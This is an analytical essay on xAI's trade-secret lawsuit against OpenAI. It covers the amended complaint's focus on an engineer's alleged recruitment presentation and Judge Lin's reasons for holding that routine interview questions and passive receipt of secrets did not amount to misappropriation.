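New facts about Li would have to concern what OpenAI asked him for, or knowingly received from him, while recruiting him, because they could not show that he had used the code as an OpenAI employee.

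## What xAI changed in its second amended complaint

xAI had three weeks to rewrite its complaint and no discovery from OpenAI to draw on. The version it filed on 17 March 2026 relied mainly on something Li had allegedly told OpenAI, where the earlier ones had relied on source code he had allegedly copied. Claims Journal reported that it focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, and the Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* (2026) described the change as a narrowing of the case.

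xAI had known about the alleged presentation from the start. In its original complaint it had said, on information and belief, that Li shared trade secrets with OpenAI "at least during an apparent interview presentation" on 13 July 2025. But that was a small part of a story about stolen code. Lin had told xAI to correct the deficiencies she had identified and change nothing else, so it made sense to develop an allegation that was already in the case.

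The February ruling also explains why xAI chose to focus on Li's alleged presentation to OpenAI. xAI had alleged that the code went to Li's personal cloud account and then to his laptop, but not that it reached OpenAI. If Li revealed secrets in a presentation to OpenAI, they reached somebody at the company. And if OpenAI had asked him to present, xAI could point to something OpenAI did before the disclosure, whereas the recruiter's "nw!" came after the download. It would not matter that Li never started work at OpenAI.

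But the change made xAI's best evidence against Li less useful, because that evidence concerned files. xAI had security logs and, by its own account, a handwritten admission that Li had taken its material, but file-transfer logs can't show what someone said in a job interview.

### Why OpenAI allegedly wanted Li

As Claims Journal and Bloomberg Law described the new allegations, xAI's account went roughly like this:

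1. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI was preparing an update to ChatGPT and knew that it "could not compete" with Grok 4 on complex reasoning.
2. OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training, which are ways of improving a model's abilities.
3. Li understood those techniques, so OpenAI went after him and the secrets he knew.
4. While recruiting him, OpenAI asked about his past projects and assessed where he would fit best. He gave a presentation about his work.
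5. The presentation disclosed xAI's secrets, and OpenAI therefore received them.

xAI had alleged a motive before. One heading in its original complaint began "Threatened by Grok" and accused OpenAI of poaching particular employees for the information it most needed. The new version was more specific, because it named a product that was in trouble, the techniques that might fix it, and a person who knew them.

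A motive of this kind is worth alleging because most companies don't want a competitor's secrets badly enough to risk a lawsuit, and a judge choosing between an innocent and a guilty explanation of the same interview might reasonably ask why OpenAI would. But the alleged motive fits both explanations about equally well, since a company behind in reinforcement learning also has an excellent lawful reason to hire an expert in it and ask him what he has done. OpenAI had said in October that valuing experience in AI was common sense and that xAI recruited in the same way. xAI was also in a poor position to know what OpenAI thought of its own unreleased product.

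### What the techniques are and why a company might keep them secret

Post-training is further training that developers give a model after it has learned general patterns from a very large collection of text, to make it better at things like following instructions and solving problems. It often includes reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model to produce high-scoring attempts more often. For example, developers may set a model mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check.

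Anyone can read about the general methods in published papers, but a company might want to hide how it makes them work. Suppose a team is choosing problems for its model to practise on. If the problems are too easy, the model learns nothing from them, and if they are too hard, it never earns a good score. The team may need months of expensive training runs to find a useful mixture, and many of those runs will fail. An engineer who knows the right mixture could explain it to a competitor in a few minutes, and the competitor could skip the failed runs.

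So xAI's theory did not require Li to hand over any code. A few slides or a frank conversation could have been enough. That makes it easier to believe that someone might reveal valuable secrets in an interview, but harder to tell those secrets apart from Li's ordinary expertise. An engineer who has spent more than a year training a large model will have better judgment about training the next one, and much of that judgment is what employers hope to get when they hire experienced people.

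xAI had put a very high value on its secrets in the separate suit against Li. It alleged that the material he took would spare competitors such as OpenAI years of engineering work and billions of dollars in research costs. It also said they could use it to understand features still in development and release their own products first. These were the plaintiff's own estimates, and they covered everything Li allegedly copied. They don't tell us what a single presentation would have been worth.

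### The presentation and the slides

When OpenAI challenged the original complaint in October 2025, it argued that xAI had not said which trade secrets Li revealed in the presentation, who saw it, or whether that person had the technical knowledge to recognise a secret. OpenAI also said xAI had not explained why OpenAI should have realised that a job candidate had no right to share the information.

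OpenAI also noticed that, in one passage, xAI had called the contents confidential rather than trade secrets. xAI's employee agreement defines confidential information more broadly, to include trade secrets and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. An embarrassing fact about a delayed product, for example, might be confidential without being a trade secret.

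xAI tried to fill some of these gaps with a set of slides that Li had created. According to heise online's *AI secrets*, the words "confidential material" appear on the first slide, and an xAI employee said that other slides contain trade secrets. The employee's statement addressed the complaint that xAI had not tied the presentation to any secrets. The label was relevant to OpenAI's knowledge, since a person who sees such a warning has at least some reason to wonder whether the speaker should be sharing what follows. xAI may have tried to identify a technical audience as well. Claims Journal's account of the June ruling refers to what OpenAI's "engineers" knew, and an engineer would be more likely than a recruiter to recognise an unpublished training method.

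xAI alleged that Li had made slides with secrets in them and that he gave a presentation. But heise online reported that the complaint did not allege that he used the slides at any point in OpenAI's application process.

A reader could easily supply the connection, because people usually make slides in order to present them. But Li might have spoken without slides or used a different set, and he might have made these for some other purpose. xAI had evidently learned what was in the slides, but it may have had nothing to indicate who else had seen them. If so, its lawyers were right not to claim otherwise. The omission still undermined the most useful detail in the new complaint, because a warning on a slide can only alert people who see it. (Lin later held that the label would not have been enough even if Li had shown it.)

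The complaint also did not accuse OpenAI of using what it had learned, according to heise online. The statute doesn't always require use, so this omission did not necessarily defeat the claim. But it fits awkwardly with the alleged motive. If OpenAI wanted xAI's methods because its own model was falling behind, one would expect it to have used them.

### The finance executive and the remaining claims

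xAI also added material about the former finance executive. OpenAI mentioned it in its response, but news coverage of the complaint has concentrated on Li and has not described these additions.

xAI's original allegations about him concerned its speed at building data centres. Sherwood News noted that xAI had finished its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, so it is easy to see why a competitor might be curious. xAI said that OpenAI had given him a job focused on data centres. It also said that he had refused to sign a termination certificate, the form on which departing employees confirm that they have returned the company's confidential material. xAI included a screenshot of his obscene email and argued that it left "little doubt as to his intentions".

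OpenAI replied in October that the executive had taken his own accusations against xAI to arbitration (a private alternative to a court case). It also said xAI had never given him access to the information he needed to do his job. If so, he may have known less than xAI suggested, although OpenAI may have meant information about xAI's finances, not its data centres.

The published accounts of Lin's June ruling discuss only Li, which suggests that the additions about the executive did not make much difference.

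xAI's list of legal claims had also become shorter in practice. The original complaint contained three:

- **Misappropriation under the DTSA.** This is the federal trade-secret claim.
- **Intentional interference with prospective economic advantage.** Under this California claim, xAI accused OpenAI of wrongfully disrupting business relationships from which it expected to benefit.
- **Unfair competition.** This claim relied on California's Unfair Competition Law.

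The interference claim seems to have no longer been part of the case by the February ruling, which dealt with the DTSA and unfair-competition claims. By the spring of 2026, the dispute was about the DTSA claim, and coverage of the second amended complaint mentions only trade secrets. If xAI repeated its unfair-competition claim, it still faced OpenAI's argument that California's trade-secret act displaced that claim entirely.

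The new allegations about Li could support the DTSA claim on the theory either that OpenAI induced him to reveal secrets by asking him to discuss his work, or that it acquired the secrets with reason to know he was breaking a duty of secrecy.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI moved to dismiss the new complaint on 31 March. MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim of trade secret* (2026) quoted OpenAI's argument that the added text focused on Li and the finance executive "and not on OpenAI's conduct". Lin had dismissed the previous version for saying too little about that conduct.

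It was also a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI allegedly asked a candidate to talk about his work and decided to recruit him because of a weakness in its own models. OpenAI had a better argument available, that companies routinely do these things without wanting anyone's secrets. Lin adopted that reasoning in June.

OpenAI also said that it did not need or want secrets from xAI, "which is failing in the marketplace and hemorrhaging talent". This partly answered the alleged motive, but on a motion to dismiss Lin could not decide which company had better technology or was better at keeping its staff.

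In a further filing on 21 April, OpenAI argued that xAI was relying on speculation and on implausible allegations, made on information and belief, about an "alleged presentation", according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing of x.Ai's US trade secret* (2026). OpenAI had already told Lin in October 2025 that discovery would show "unequivocally" that the presentation did not happen. In its answer to the complaint, filed the same day, it admitted that it had been in contact with Li about a job in July but denied that he had given an interview presentation, or shown any slides, on 13 July.

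The denial in OpenAI's answer is tied to 13 July. News reports about the second amended complaint describe a presentation during recruitment but don't say when it happened, so it is hard to tell whether the denial would cover the event xAI meant in that complaint. The statement in the October motion sounds broader, but it also responded to the allegation about 13 July.

OpenAI's denial that there was a presentation could not help it win a motion to dismiss, because Lin had to take xAI's specific factual allegations as true. xAI had not yet had a chance to test the denial in discovery, where Li could testify about what he did and OpenAI could produce its interview schedule and the messages of the people who met him.

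OpenAI said that the presentation never happened, then immediately argued that xAI's claim would fail "even taking this allegation as true". A defendant can consistently deny an allegation and also argue that it would not amount to a legal wrong if it were true, but only the second argument can end a case before discovery.

The rule required Lin to disregard OpenAI's denial that there had been a presentation. But it did not require her to assume that Li showed OpenAI the slides marked "confidential material", because xAI had not alleged that he did.

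## Why asking about past work was not inducement

In her June order, Lin had to assume that Li presented his work to OpenAI, and she first considered what this suggested about OpenAI. xAI said OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking him to discuss his past work. Lin held that the request did not support an inference of inducement.

### The step from a question to encouragement

xAI relied on three facts. OpenAI needed to know more about reinforcement learning and post-training, Li knew how xAI did both, and OpenAI asked him about his work. On this theory nobody at OpenAI had to mention secrets. When a company with that need put the question to an engineer with that knowledge, the question itself was the encouragement.

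Lin replied that xAI "equates" asking candidates about their experience with encouraging them to divulge trade secrets, in a passage quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). Set out in steps, her reasoning is roughly this:

1. To allege inducement, xAI needed facts from which one could plausibly infer that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal something confidential or secret.
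2. The facts it alleged were that OpenAI needed what Li knew and asked him to discuss his previous work.
3. Asking candidates to discuss their previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process".
4. A routine request does not, without more, suggest that the employer is after secrets.
5. xAI alleged nothing more that would give this request a different meaning.
6. So xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets.

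Lin could accept all three of xAI's facts and still reach this conclusion. To treat the question as encouragement, xAI had to assume either that Li could not answer without revealing secrets or that OpenAI expected him to reveal them, and Lin rejected both assumptions.

Candidates can usually answer such questions without revealing secrets. An engineer might say that her team's training runs kept failing for a month, that she found the cause, and that she persuaded two other teams to change their methods. The interviewers would learn a lot about her without learning what the cause was. The statute's wording also favours Lin's reading. The improper act it describes is inducing a *breach* of a duty of secrecy, and a request that someone can satisfy without a breach is not an obvious example.

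The ordinary explanation for OpenAI's question was that it wanted to know how good Li was and, as Bloomberg Law reported, where he would best fit. A candidate's last job is often the best evidence of both. Li had joined xAI the same year he finished his doctorate, so an interviewer who avoided xAI would have had little to discuss except his research at Stanford.

In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff facing an equally plausible innocent explanation must allege facts that tend to exclude it (*In re Century Aluminum*, 2013). Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden applied this rule to what OpenAI knew about Li's disclosures when she defended Lin's ruling in "File first, pay later", an essay posted alongside the firm's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The rule seems to fit the interview question at least as well.

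### What "without more" leaves open

Lawyers use "without more" to mean "on these facts alone", so Lin left open the possibility that an interview question could be inducement on other facts. heise online's summary, that such a routine question cannot be interpreted as incitement, is therefore a little too broad. The same question might be interpreted differently if the complaint had included more detail about how OpenAI asked it.

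The content of the question matters too. Here are two invented requests, neither of which anyone has attributed to OpenAI:

> Tell us about a project you worked on at your last company and what you contributed to it.

> What mix of easy and hard problems did your last company use to train its newest model, and what mixes did it try first?

The first question leaves the candidate free to decide what to say. The second asks for unpublished training settings, and a candidate cannot answer it properly without disclosing them. It is also a poor test of ability, since someone who had read the settings in an internal document could answer it as well as the person who worked them out. An interviewer in the same field would know this, so a judge could reasonably infer that the interviewer wanted the settings.

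Many technical questions fall in between. An interviewer who asks "How would you choose practice problems for our model?" is asking for the candidate's judgment, but an expert might naturally answer with what worked at their last company. Lin did not have to decide when such a question becomes improper, because xAI alleged only a general request.

An invented example may help show why a general request counted for so little. Suppose that 100 AI companies each interview a competitor's engineer, and that 5 of them want secrets while 95 only want to judge the engineer. Practically all of them will ask about previous work, so if one company asked, the chance that it wanted secrets is still about 5 in 100. Now suppose that 4 of the 5 ask for unpublished training settings, and so does 1 of the 95, perhaps through carelessness. If a company asked for the settings, the chance that it wanted secrets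 is 4 in 5. Judges don't calculate like this, and a complaint doesn't have to show that its claim is probably true. But a fact only helps distinguish a guilty company from an innocent one if it is more common among the guilty.

Apple alleged more specific requests when it sued OpenAI in the same federal district on 10 July 2026, less than a month after Lin's ruling. Tishler used Apple's complaint as her example of "something more". According to Apple, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, used Apple's internal codenames to ask candidates about unreleased products. He also allegedly told them to bring prototypes and "actual parts", such as batteries and logic boards, for "show and tell". One candidate reportedly said he "didn't even know we could take those from the office".

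If those allegations are true, the requests are hard to explain as a way of finding out where someone would fit. A candidate who heard a codename would know exactly which secret project the interviewer meant, and a prototype usually belongs to the employer. OpenAI has said it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Apple and OpenAI were still fighting over the allegations at the end of November, according to AppleInsider's *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI* (2026). So Apple's complaint illustrates what xAI's lacked, but it isn't evidence about how OpenAI interviewed Li.

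### The consequences for other employers

Lin also wrote that ruling the other way would "potentially expose employers to liability" whenever they asked about a candidate's past work.

An employer would not lose a trade-secret case merely for asking about past work, because the former employer would still have to prove that the candidate revealed a trade secret, along with the other elements of the claim. The more immediate risk is being sued and going through discovery. If an ordinary question were enough to allege inducement, a company that suspected a leak could demand the interviewers' notes and messages. Some companies might sue partly to discourage competitors from hiring their staff. An employer also has much less control over a candidate's answers than over its own questions.

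It isn't clear whether Lin meant the effect on other employers as an independent reason to dismiss the claim. If she did, it would be a weak one, because that effect doesn't show what OpenAI was doing when it interviewed Li. If xAI's facts had suggested inducement, Lin could not have dismissed the claim just because similar claims would be a nuisance for other employers. Souter did consider the cost of discovery in *Twombly*, but he used it to explain why complaints need to contain enough facts. A judge still has to decide whether a particular complaint contains enough.

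Lin's remark about the consequences for employers works better as support for her finding that xAI's inference was implausible. Almost any company that recruits an expert from a competitor needs knowledge it lacks, picks someone who has it, and asks about that person's work. If those facts suggested inducement by OpenAI, they would suggest it about nearly everyone who hires experienced people. Most of those employers are presumably not trying to obtain secrets, so these facts are a poor way to identify the ones that are. This seems to be the fairest reading of Lin's remark, although the same concern could also make a judge more cautious in a close case.

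xAI could object that Lin exaggerated how far its theory went. It had alleged a particular weakness in OpenAI's models and a presentation in which Li actually disclosed secrets, so a ruling in its favour need not have covered *every* question about past work. There is something to this. But a company's need for better technology is easy to allege about any competitor, and a plaintiff who suspects that a candidate disclosed something can usually say so on information and belief. A rule limited to those circumstances might not have stayed limited for long.

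Lin had raised a similar concern in February when she rejected vicarious liability, but in that ruling she could also rely on the rule about mere possession. Her June reasoning protects employers earlier, while they are still deciding whom to hire. Its closest legal support is California's policy of letting people change jobs.

Tishler pointed to *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020), which shows how this policy can protect an employer. Apple was accused of taking secrets through the people it hired. A California appeals court ruled in its favour, on the principle that hiring someone who retains a competitor's knowledge is not misappropriation without some independent wrongful act. The reasoning was much the same as in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. A rule that made it risky to ask about someone's last job would act partly like a noncompete agreement, because an engineer who cannot talk about recent work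 will have trouble getting hired for similar work.

Companies also tend to be on both sides of this issue. Apple now accuses OpenAI of obtaining secrets through recruits. OpenAI has alleged that one of its former employees took confidential files to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. xAI's own founders came from competitors, and the company would presumably not want to defend every question it has asked a recruit.

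### Whether OpenAI's motive made the question less innocent

xAI's best reply is that the same words can mean different things depending on who says them and why. Imagine a builder who is preparing a sealed bid for a bridge. He interviews an estimator from a rival firm and asks what she has been working on lately. If both of them know that her firm is bidding for the same bridge, she may well understand that he would like to hear about the bid, though he hasn't said so.

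xAI could tell a similar story about OpenAI, which allegedly knew that it was behind and asked an engineer from the company ahead of it to explain his work. Li wanted the job, which gave him a reason to be more forthcoming than he should have been. A company in OpenAI's position might see no need to ask for secrets directly, and might prefer not to leave evidence that it had.

This reply shows that motive is relevant, but OpenAI's alleged motive was much less specific than the builder's. The builder would gain from one figure that he has no legitimate way to learn from the estimator, whereas OpenAI could meet its alleged need lawfully by hiring an expert. If all 100 companies in the invented example had fallen behind a competitor, perhaps 10 would be after secrets instead of 5. But the other 90 would also look for an engineer who understood the techniques they were struggling with and ask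 about that engineer's work.

xAI might say that it only needed a plausible claim, and that the innocent explanation does not rule out the guilty one. OpenAI could have wanted to assess Li *and* hoped to pick up something useful along the way. That is true, and it makes the case closer than the word "routine" suggests. Still, hoping to hear a secret is a state of mind, whereas inducement requires the company to do something that encourages the disclosure. Even if Li's interviewers had such a hope, xAI needed a fact suggesting that they conveyed it to him. They might have pressed him for details after he hesitated, for instance, or told him that his chances depended on how much he could share about Grok 4's training.

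The main public challenge to the ruling has come from xAI's lawyers, who argued in their opening appeal brief that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and was "supplying a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability", as quoted in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

The worry about a roadmap is reasonable. A company that wanted secrets could choose its candidates carefully, ask only open questions, and wait for someone to say too much. If it then used a secret while having reason to know that the candidate had a duty to protect it, it would still be liable, but outsiders may never find out about the use. The description "impossibly high" is harder to accept, because Apple's complaint suggests that a plaintiff can sometimes allege an improper request in detail, whether or not Apple can prove its own allegation.

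xAI also had a theory of inducement that did not depend on how OpenAI phrased its questions. OpenAI remained interested in Li after the alleged presentation, and a candidate who has revealed secrets and finds the employer still keen might conclude that it wants more of them. In Tishler's account of the order, this continued interest could show inducement only if OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li had disclosed trade secrets. If the interviewers thought they had heard an ordinary talk about his work, they would not have been encouraging him to reveal secrets by staying in touch.

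## What OpenAI knew, and whether hearing a secret is enough

Lin did not think xAI had alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that Li had disclosed trade secrets. This defeated the theory based on OpenAI's continued interest in Li. It also counted against the simpler theory that OpenAI acquired the secrets by listening to him, because liability for acquisition also depends on knowledge. Lin rejected that simpler theory for another reason too: xAI alleged only that OpenAI received what Li presented, and in her view receiving a secret is not the same as acquiring it.

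### The inferences xAI needed

xAI relied on the slides Li had made, with the words "confidential material" on the first one. To get from those words to what OpenAI's engineers knew, a reader has to infer four things:

1. Li showed the slides to OpenAI, or read them aloud.
2. What he showed or said was detailed enough to reveal a trade secret.
3. The people listening noticed the words "confidential material".
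4. They took the words to mean that xAI's trade secrets would follow.

**Showing the slides.** The complaint did not allege this, as heise online noted.

An xAI employee had said that some of the slides contain trade secrets, but a speaker can give the talk without revealing them, by skipping slides or leaving out the part of a method that makes it valuable. For example, an engineer can tell interviewers that his team gave its model harder problems as it improved without saying which problems, or when.

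Published accounts of the order don't mention a separate ruling on this point, but the same point has decided other claims. In *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation*, a 2025 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Valeo argued that one of its former engineers had disclosed a parking-technology secret in an email at Nvidia. The judge found that the email contained only "a technical comment and a high-level suggestion of a possible solution", and ruled for Nvidia on that secret. Valeo had already been through discovery and needed evidence, whereas xAI needed only plausible allegations. Even so, the decision shows that an engineer can comment on a technical problem and suggest a general solution without disclosing a trade secret.

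If Li showed the slides on a screen, it is easy to infer that the audience noticed the label, since it was on the first slide. If he spoke without showing them, the audience could have noticed the label only if he read it out.

Lin held that even if Li had shown the label, OpenAI's engineers need not have concluded that xAI's trade secrets were coming. Both heise online and Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden report that she saw two innocent readings. The label might have referred to a non-disclosure agreement that Li had signed with OpenAI when he applied, or to xAI material that was sensitive or internal but not a trade secret.

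The non-disclosure agreement seems a slightly strained explanation for the warning on Li's slides. Companies usually ask candidates to sign such agreements to protect their own information, so it isn't obvious why a candidate would mention one on slides he made himself. Still, some people label everything they prepare for a confidential process, and Tishler describes Li's obligation as covering the recruitment itself.

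The other reading fits how companies use the word. xAI's employee agreement treats trade secrets as one kind of confidential information. Graves (2025), a San Francisco lawyer writing in the *Texas Intellectual Property Law Journal*, argued that trade-secret statutes impose no liability for acquiring or using information that falls short of a trade secret, and criticised two decisions for loose language that could lead later courts to think otherwise. If the law permits a company to receive material that is sensitive but not a trade secret, an engineer who reasonably thinks he is seeing such material has no particular reason to think he is taking part in misappropriation.

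### How much "reason to know" should require

The reading about sensitive material is open to an objection, though. Under the DTSA's acquisition branch, the test is whether a person had reason to know that someone got the secret by *improper means*, which include breaching a duty of secrecy. If a competitor's employee shows engineers a slide of his employer's confidential data, the engineers can see that he probably shouldn't. They may not know whether the data meets the statutory definition of a trade secret, but it would be odd if that protected them.

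OpenAI could respond by citing *Navigation Holdings*, which also required reason to know that the information was a trade secret. Tishler's summary suggests that Lin expected this too. Her distinction between secret and sensitive material matters a good deal under that requirement, but less under a more literal reading of the statute.

There were other possible clues besides the label. OpenAI's engineers presumably knew where Li worked, and an expert who hears how a competitor trained its newest model may realise that none of it has been published. That isn't conclusive, since several AI companies can work out the same unpublished method, and a candidate may be describing his own ideas for the future. But if xAI had alleged that Li showed the label and then a slide of unpublished settings from Grok 4's training, these innocent explanations would have seemed weak. So the bigger weakness in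 xAI's case was that it didn't allege Li showed the slides at all.

A more generous court might have given the circumstances more weight. In 2026 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, revived *EnvTech v. DeBusk*, a racketeering lawsuit based on trade-secret theft. An industrial cleaning company had sued a competitor's chief executive over its process for cleaning oil refineries. According to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), the court thought the company had adequately alleged that he knowingly took part in the theft. He had tried to expand into the company's market, known that its former employees understood its methods, and overseen the marketing of services based on their expertise.

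Like the cleaning company, xAI alleged that a competitor needed to catch up and recruited someone who knew how. But the cleaning company also alleged that its competitor was trying to sell what the recruits knew, and that the competitor's chief executive habitually hired people and directed them to use their former employers' secrets. xAI did not allege that OpenAI had used anything it learned from Li.

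On 5 June 2026, ten days before Lin's ruling, a court in the same district let part of *Joby Aero v. Archer Aviation* go ahead. Joby, which is developing electric aircraft, alleged that a departing employee had accessed the confidential terms of a deal with a property developer and then left for its rival Archer. Two days later, the developer reported that Archer had learned of the same terms. WilmerHale reported that the court found it reasonable to infer that the employee had disclosed them. Joby had no more access to Archer's internal information than xAI had to OpenAI's, but the developer had told Joby what Archer had learned.

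### Receiving and acquiring

Lin's other holding did not depend on the slides. By Tishler's account, she held that acquiring a trade secret requires active conduct. OpenAI's later request for attorney's fees quotes her as finding that xAI had alleged at most "passive receipt of trade secrets", which is "not enough". A candidate who volunteers a former employer's secrets therefore gets himself into trouble, but that alone does not make the new employer liable for acquiring them.

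How far the holding goes depends on what Lin was assuming. Tishler says it applies even if Li did disclose secrets, while heise online says it applies even if OpenAI knew that Li had obtained the secrets unlawfully and was making them available. The broader reading is much more controversial, because a company that recognises a secret and keeps listening is harder to defend than one that had no reason to recognise it.

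Section 1839(5)(A) of the DTSA covers the "acquisition of a trade secret of another" by a person with the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't specify whether the person has to seek the secret out. The DTSA doesn't define "acquisition", and the word's ordinary meaning doesn't help much, since people can acquire a house by buying it or acquire a nickname without doing anything.

### *Silvaco v. Intel*

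Tishler wrote that Lin's reasoning "tracks" a California decision, *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp* (Rushing, 2010), though Lin may not have cited it in the June order. Silvaco made software for simulating electronic circuits. It accused a competitor, Circuit Semantics, of building stolen source code into a rival program with the help of two former Silvaco employees, and won a judgment against it. Silvaco then sued companies that had bought the program, including Intel.

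Programmers write source code, which a separate process turns into instructions for a machine. Intel had only the finished program, and nobody could read Silvaco's secrets in it. The appeals court ruled for Intel because the company had never possessed the secrets.

Most of the opinion concerns whether Intel *used* the source code by running the program. Rushing compared the code to a recipe and the program to a pie. Someone who eats the pie does not use the recipe as the baker does, even after hearing that the baker stole it. Rushing also worried that the opposite rule would expose every software buyer to a lawsuit over its supplier's conduct. Lin later had a similar worry about employers who interview job candidates.

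Rushing thought that "acquire" "implies more than passive reception" and suggests conduct aimed at getting control of something, although a dictionary gave "receive" and "come into possession of" as its broadest meanings. He wrote that people don't ordinarily acquire things inadvertently. Someone who passively receives a secret, and neither discloses nor uses it, would therefore not be guilty of misappropriation.

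This helps OpenAI, but less than it first appears to. Intel never had the source code, so the court did not need to decide what would have happened if it had. Rushing declined to fix "the outer limits of acquisition". He was also interpreting California's trade-secret act, while xAI sued under the federal one. The judge in *Valeo* noted that the two acts define misappropriation very similarly, so a federal judge has good reason to consult the California opinion, but it does not settle what Congress meant.

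A more basic problem with relying on the passage is that Rushing treated "passively" and "inadvertently" as if they meant the same thing. A person can receive a secret passively while knowing exactly what it is. That difference did not matter for Intel, but it would matter for OpenAI if its engineers had recognised the secrets.

In *Silvaco*, Rushing also cited an earlier California decision, *San Jose Construction v. S.B.C.C.*, for the rule that improper acquisition can be misappropriation on its own, even if no use follows. In that case, a man named Foust brought a construction company's files to its competitor South Bay. Proskauer's *San Jose Constr., Inc. v. S.B.C.C., Inc* (2007) describes how the files ended up on South Bay's computers and in its project binders. The appeals court sent the case back for trial on whether South Bay had used the secrets *or* acquired them through Foust.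 A company that merely hears a talk has done nothing comparable to loading files onto its computers, which is a fairly clear way of taking control of them.

A company can possess a secret that it acquired innocently, such as a document that a new employee forgot to delete from a laptop. Tishler explained that treating passive receipt as acquisition "edges toward" liability for mere possession, which was also Lin's concern in February. A rule against knowingly receiving a secret would come less close to that, because the company with the forgotten document would not be liable.

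### Federal decisions on either side

The clearest federal support for Lin comes from *Business Solutions v. Ganatra* (2020). Tishler quotes the federal court in California as holding that people acquire a trade secret when they "actively seek to gain ownership or control" of it, but not when they passively receive it, which is nearly the same rule Lin applied.

Other federal courts have stressed that a plaintiff does not have to show use or disclosure. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) describes a suit by a company called Columbia against employees who had downloaded its files. Columbia could not show that they had used or disclosed the files. The court still thought there was enough for a trial, because under the "plain language" of the DTSA, acquiring a secret by breaching a duty of secrecy can be misappropriation. Lin could accept this decision entirely, since the employees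 had downloaded the files themselves and she did not deny that acquisition can be sufficient.

In *SambaSafety v. InformData*, a Delaware case, a company allegedly got secrets from someone else. The defendant argued that only the individual who took the software had acquired it wrongfully, according to JD Supra's *Court Recommends That SambaSafety’s DTSA Claim Against InformData Proceed*. The magistrate judge disagreed and recommended letting the claim continue. However, the allegations included a sale of the technology, and a company that buys something has acted to get it.

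xAI could make better use of another Delaware decision, because it involved job interviews. Noreika (2025), in *Digital Diagnostics Inc. v. Justin White and AEYE Health Inc*, refused to dismiss a claim against AEYE, which makes AI eye examinations. Digital Diagnostics had fired White, a sales representative. He allegedly saved hundreds of its documents within minutes of losing his job, then told AEYE during interviews that he could bring "a few dozen hot leads". After AEYE hired him, he gave it more than 5,500 customer contacts.

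AEYE argued, much as OpenAI might have, that even if it had received secrets from White, it had not acquired them improperly. Noreika found the allegations of improper acquisition "overwhelming". According to those allegations, AEYE's executives pursued White to enlarge their customer base, repeatedly discussed how he could use what he knew from Digital Diagnostics, and then accepted his list. In Noreika's analysis, accepting material from a recruit can be part of acquiring it.

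But AEYE's managers allegedly did more than listen, using the interviews to check White's leads and get a list of the bigger ones from him. Noreika also relied on allegations that White kept using his former employer's secrets at AEYE. So her decision conflicts with a broad reading of Lin's holding, under which receiving a secret never counts, but perhaps not with a narrow one. Lin might well have let a claim proceed if xAI had alleged that OpenAI's engineers asked Li for his slides and passed them around.

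Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges an even clearer case of someone taking secrets rather than passively receiving them. Apple claims that a former engineer, Chang Liu, exploited a login bug and downloaded dozens of confidential Apple files while working for OpenAI. If he did, Apple would still have to connect his conduct to OpenAI.

### The person who knows and keeps listening

An invented example helps separate what people know from what they do. Anna, Ben and Carla each work for a different battery maker, and each interviews an engineer from a competitor. In each interview, the engineer begins to explain his employer's secret coating recipe without being asked.

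- Anna doesn't realise that it is a secret, and has no reason to.
- Ben realises after a sentence or two and stops the interview.
- Carla realises just as quickly, but says nothing and lets him talk for half an hour.

Anna's company should not be liable, and the knowledge requirement already protects it. Ben's company would also have a strong defence, since he ended the disclosure as soon as he understood it. Carla's case is the reason to doubt Lin's broader holding. She got the recipe, knew that the engineer was breaking a duty of secrecy, and kept listening when she could have stopped him. If "acquisition" has its broad meaning, section 1839(5)(A) describes what she did almost exactly.

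The statute's purpose also seems to count against Judge Lin's reading. Carla can't forget the recipe, and her company could use it to avoid months of failed experiments without anyone outside noticing. If the owner can sue only after finding evidence of use, the remedy may come too late or not at all. That is a good reason for Congress to have made acquisition unlawful by itself.

OpenAI's most persuasive reply is that the DTSA has other rules for Carla. If her company uses or discloses the recipe, it will be liable, because she knew that it came from someone with a duty to protect it. Congress wrote that rule specifically for secrets that reach a company through such a person, and it covers disclosure and use. If knowingly hearing the recipe were already misappropriation, the rule would be needed much less often, though it would still cover a company that learned only later where a secret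 had come from.

Requiring active conduct would not make the acquisition branch pointless either. A company that buys stolen files acts deliberately to get them whether or not it knows they are stolen, so a court would still need to ask what it knew. It also helps OpenAI's case that an interviewer may need a few minutes to work out whether something a candidate blurts out is a secret, a boast or something from a conference talk.

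On balance, the objection seems stronger where the listener really does know. The difficulty of recognising a secret is a reason to be careful before finding that someone knew, which the statute already allows for, but it is a weak reason to excuse someone who did. Carla's silence is also not obviously passive, because she decided to let the engineer continue so that she could learn the rest.

xAI did not allege that anyone at OpenAI recognised a secret and then let Li go on, asked for the next slide or kept a copy. "Passive receipt" was therefore a fair description of what the complaint alleged. OpenAI had allegedly taken the active step of asking Li to talk about his work, but Lin had already found that this was a request to hear about his experience, not a request for secrets.

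### What would have to change for the claim to revive

Lin's findings block different versions of xAI's claim, so reversing one of them would not necessarily bring the claim back.

| xAI's theory | What stands in its way |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's question induced Li to reveal secrets | The question was a routine part of hiring |
| OpenAI's continued interest encouraged him to reveal or take more | OpenAI had no reason to know that he had revealed any |
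| OpenAI acquired secrets by hearing the presentation | OpenAI had no reason to know, and passive receipt is not acquisition |

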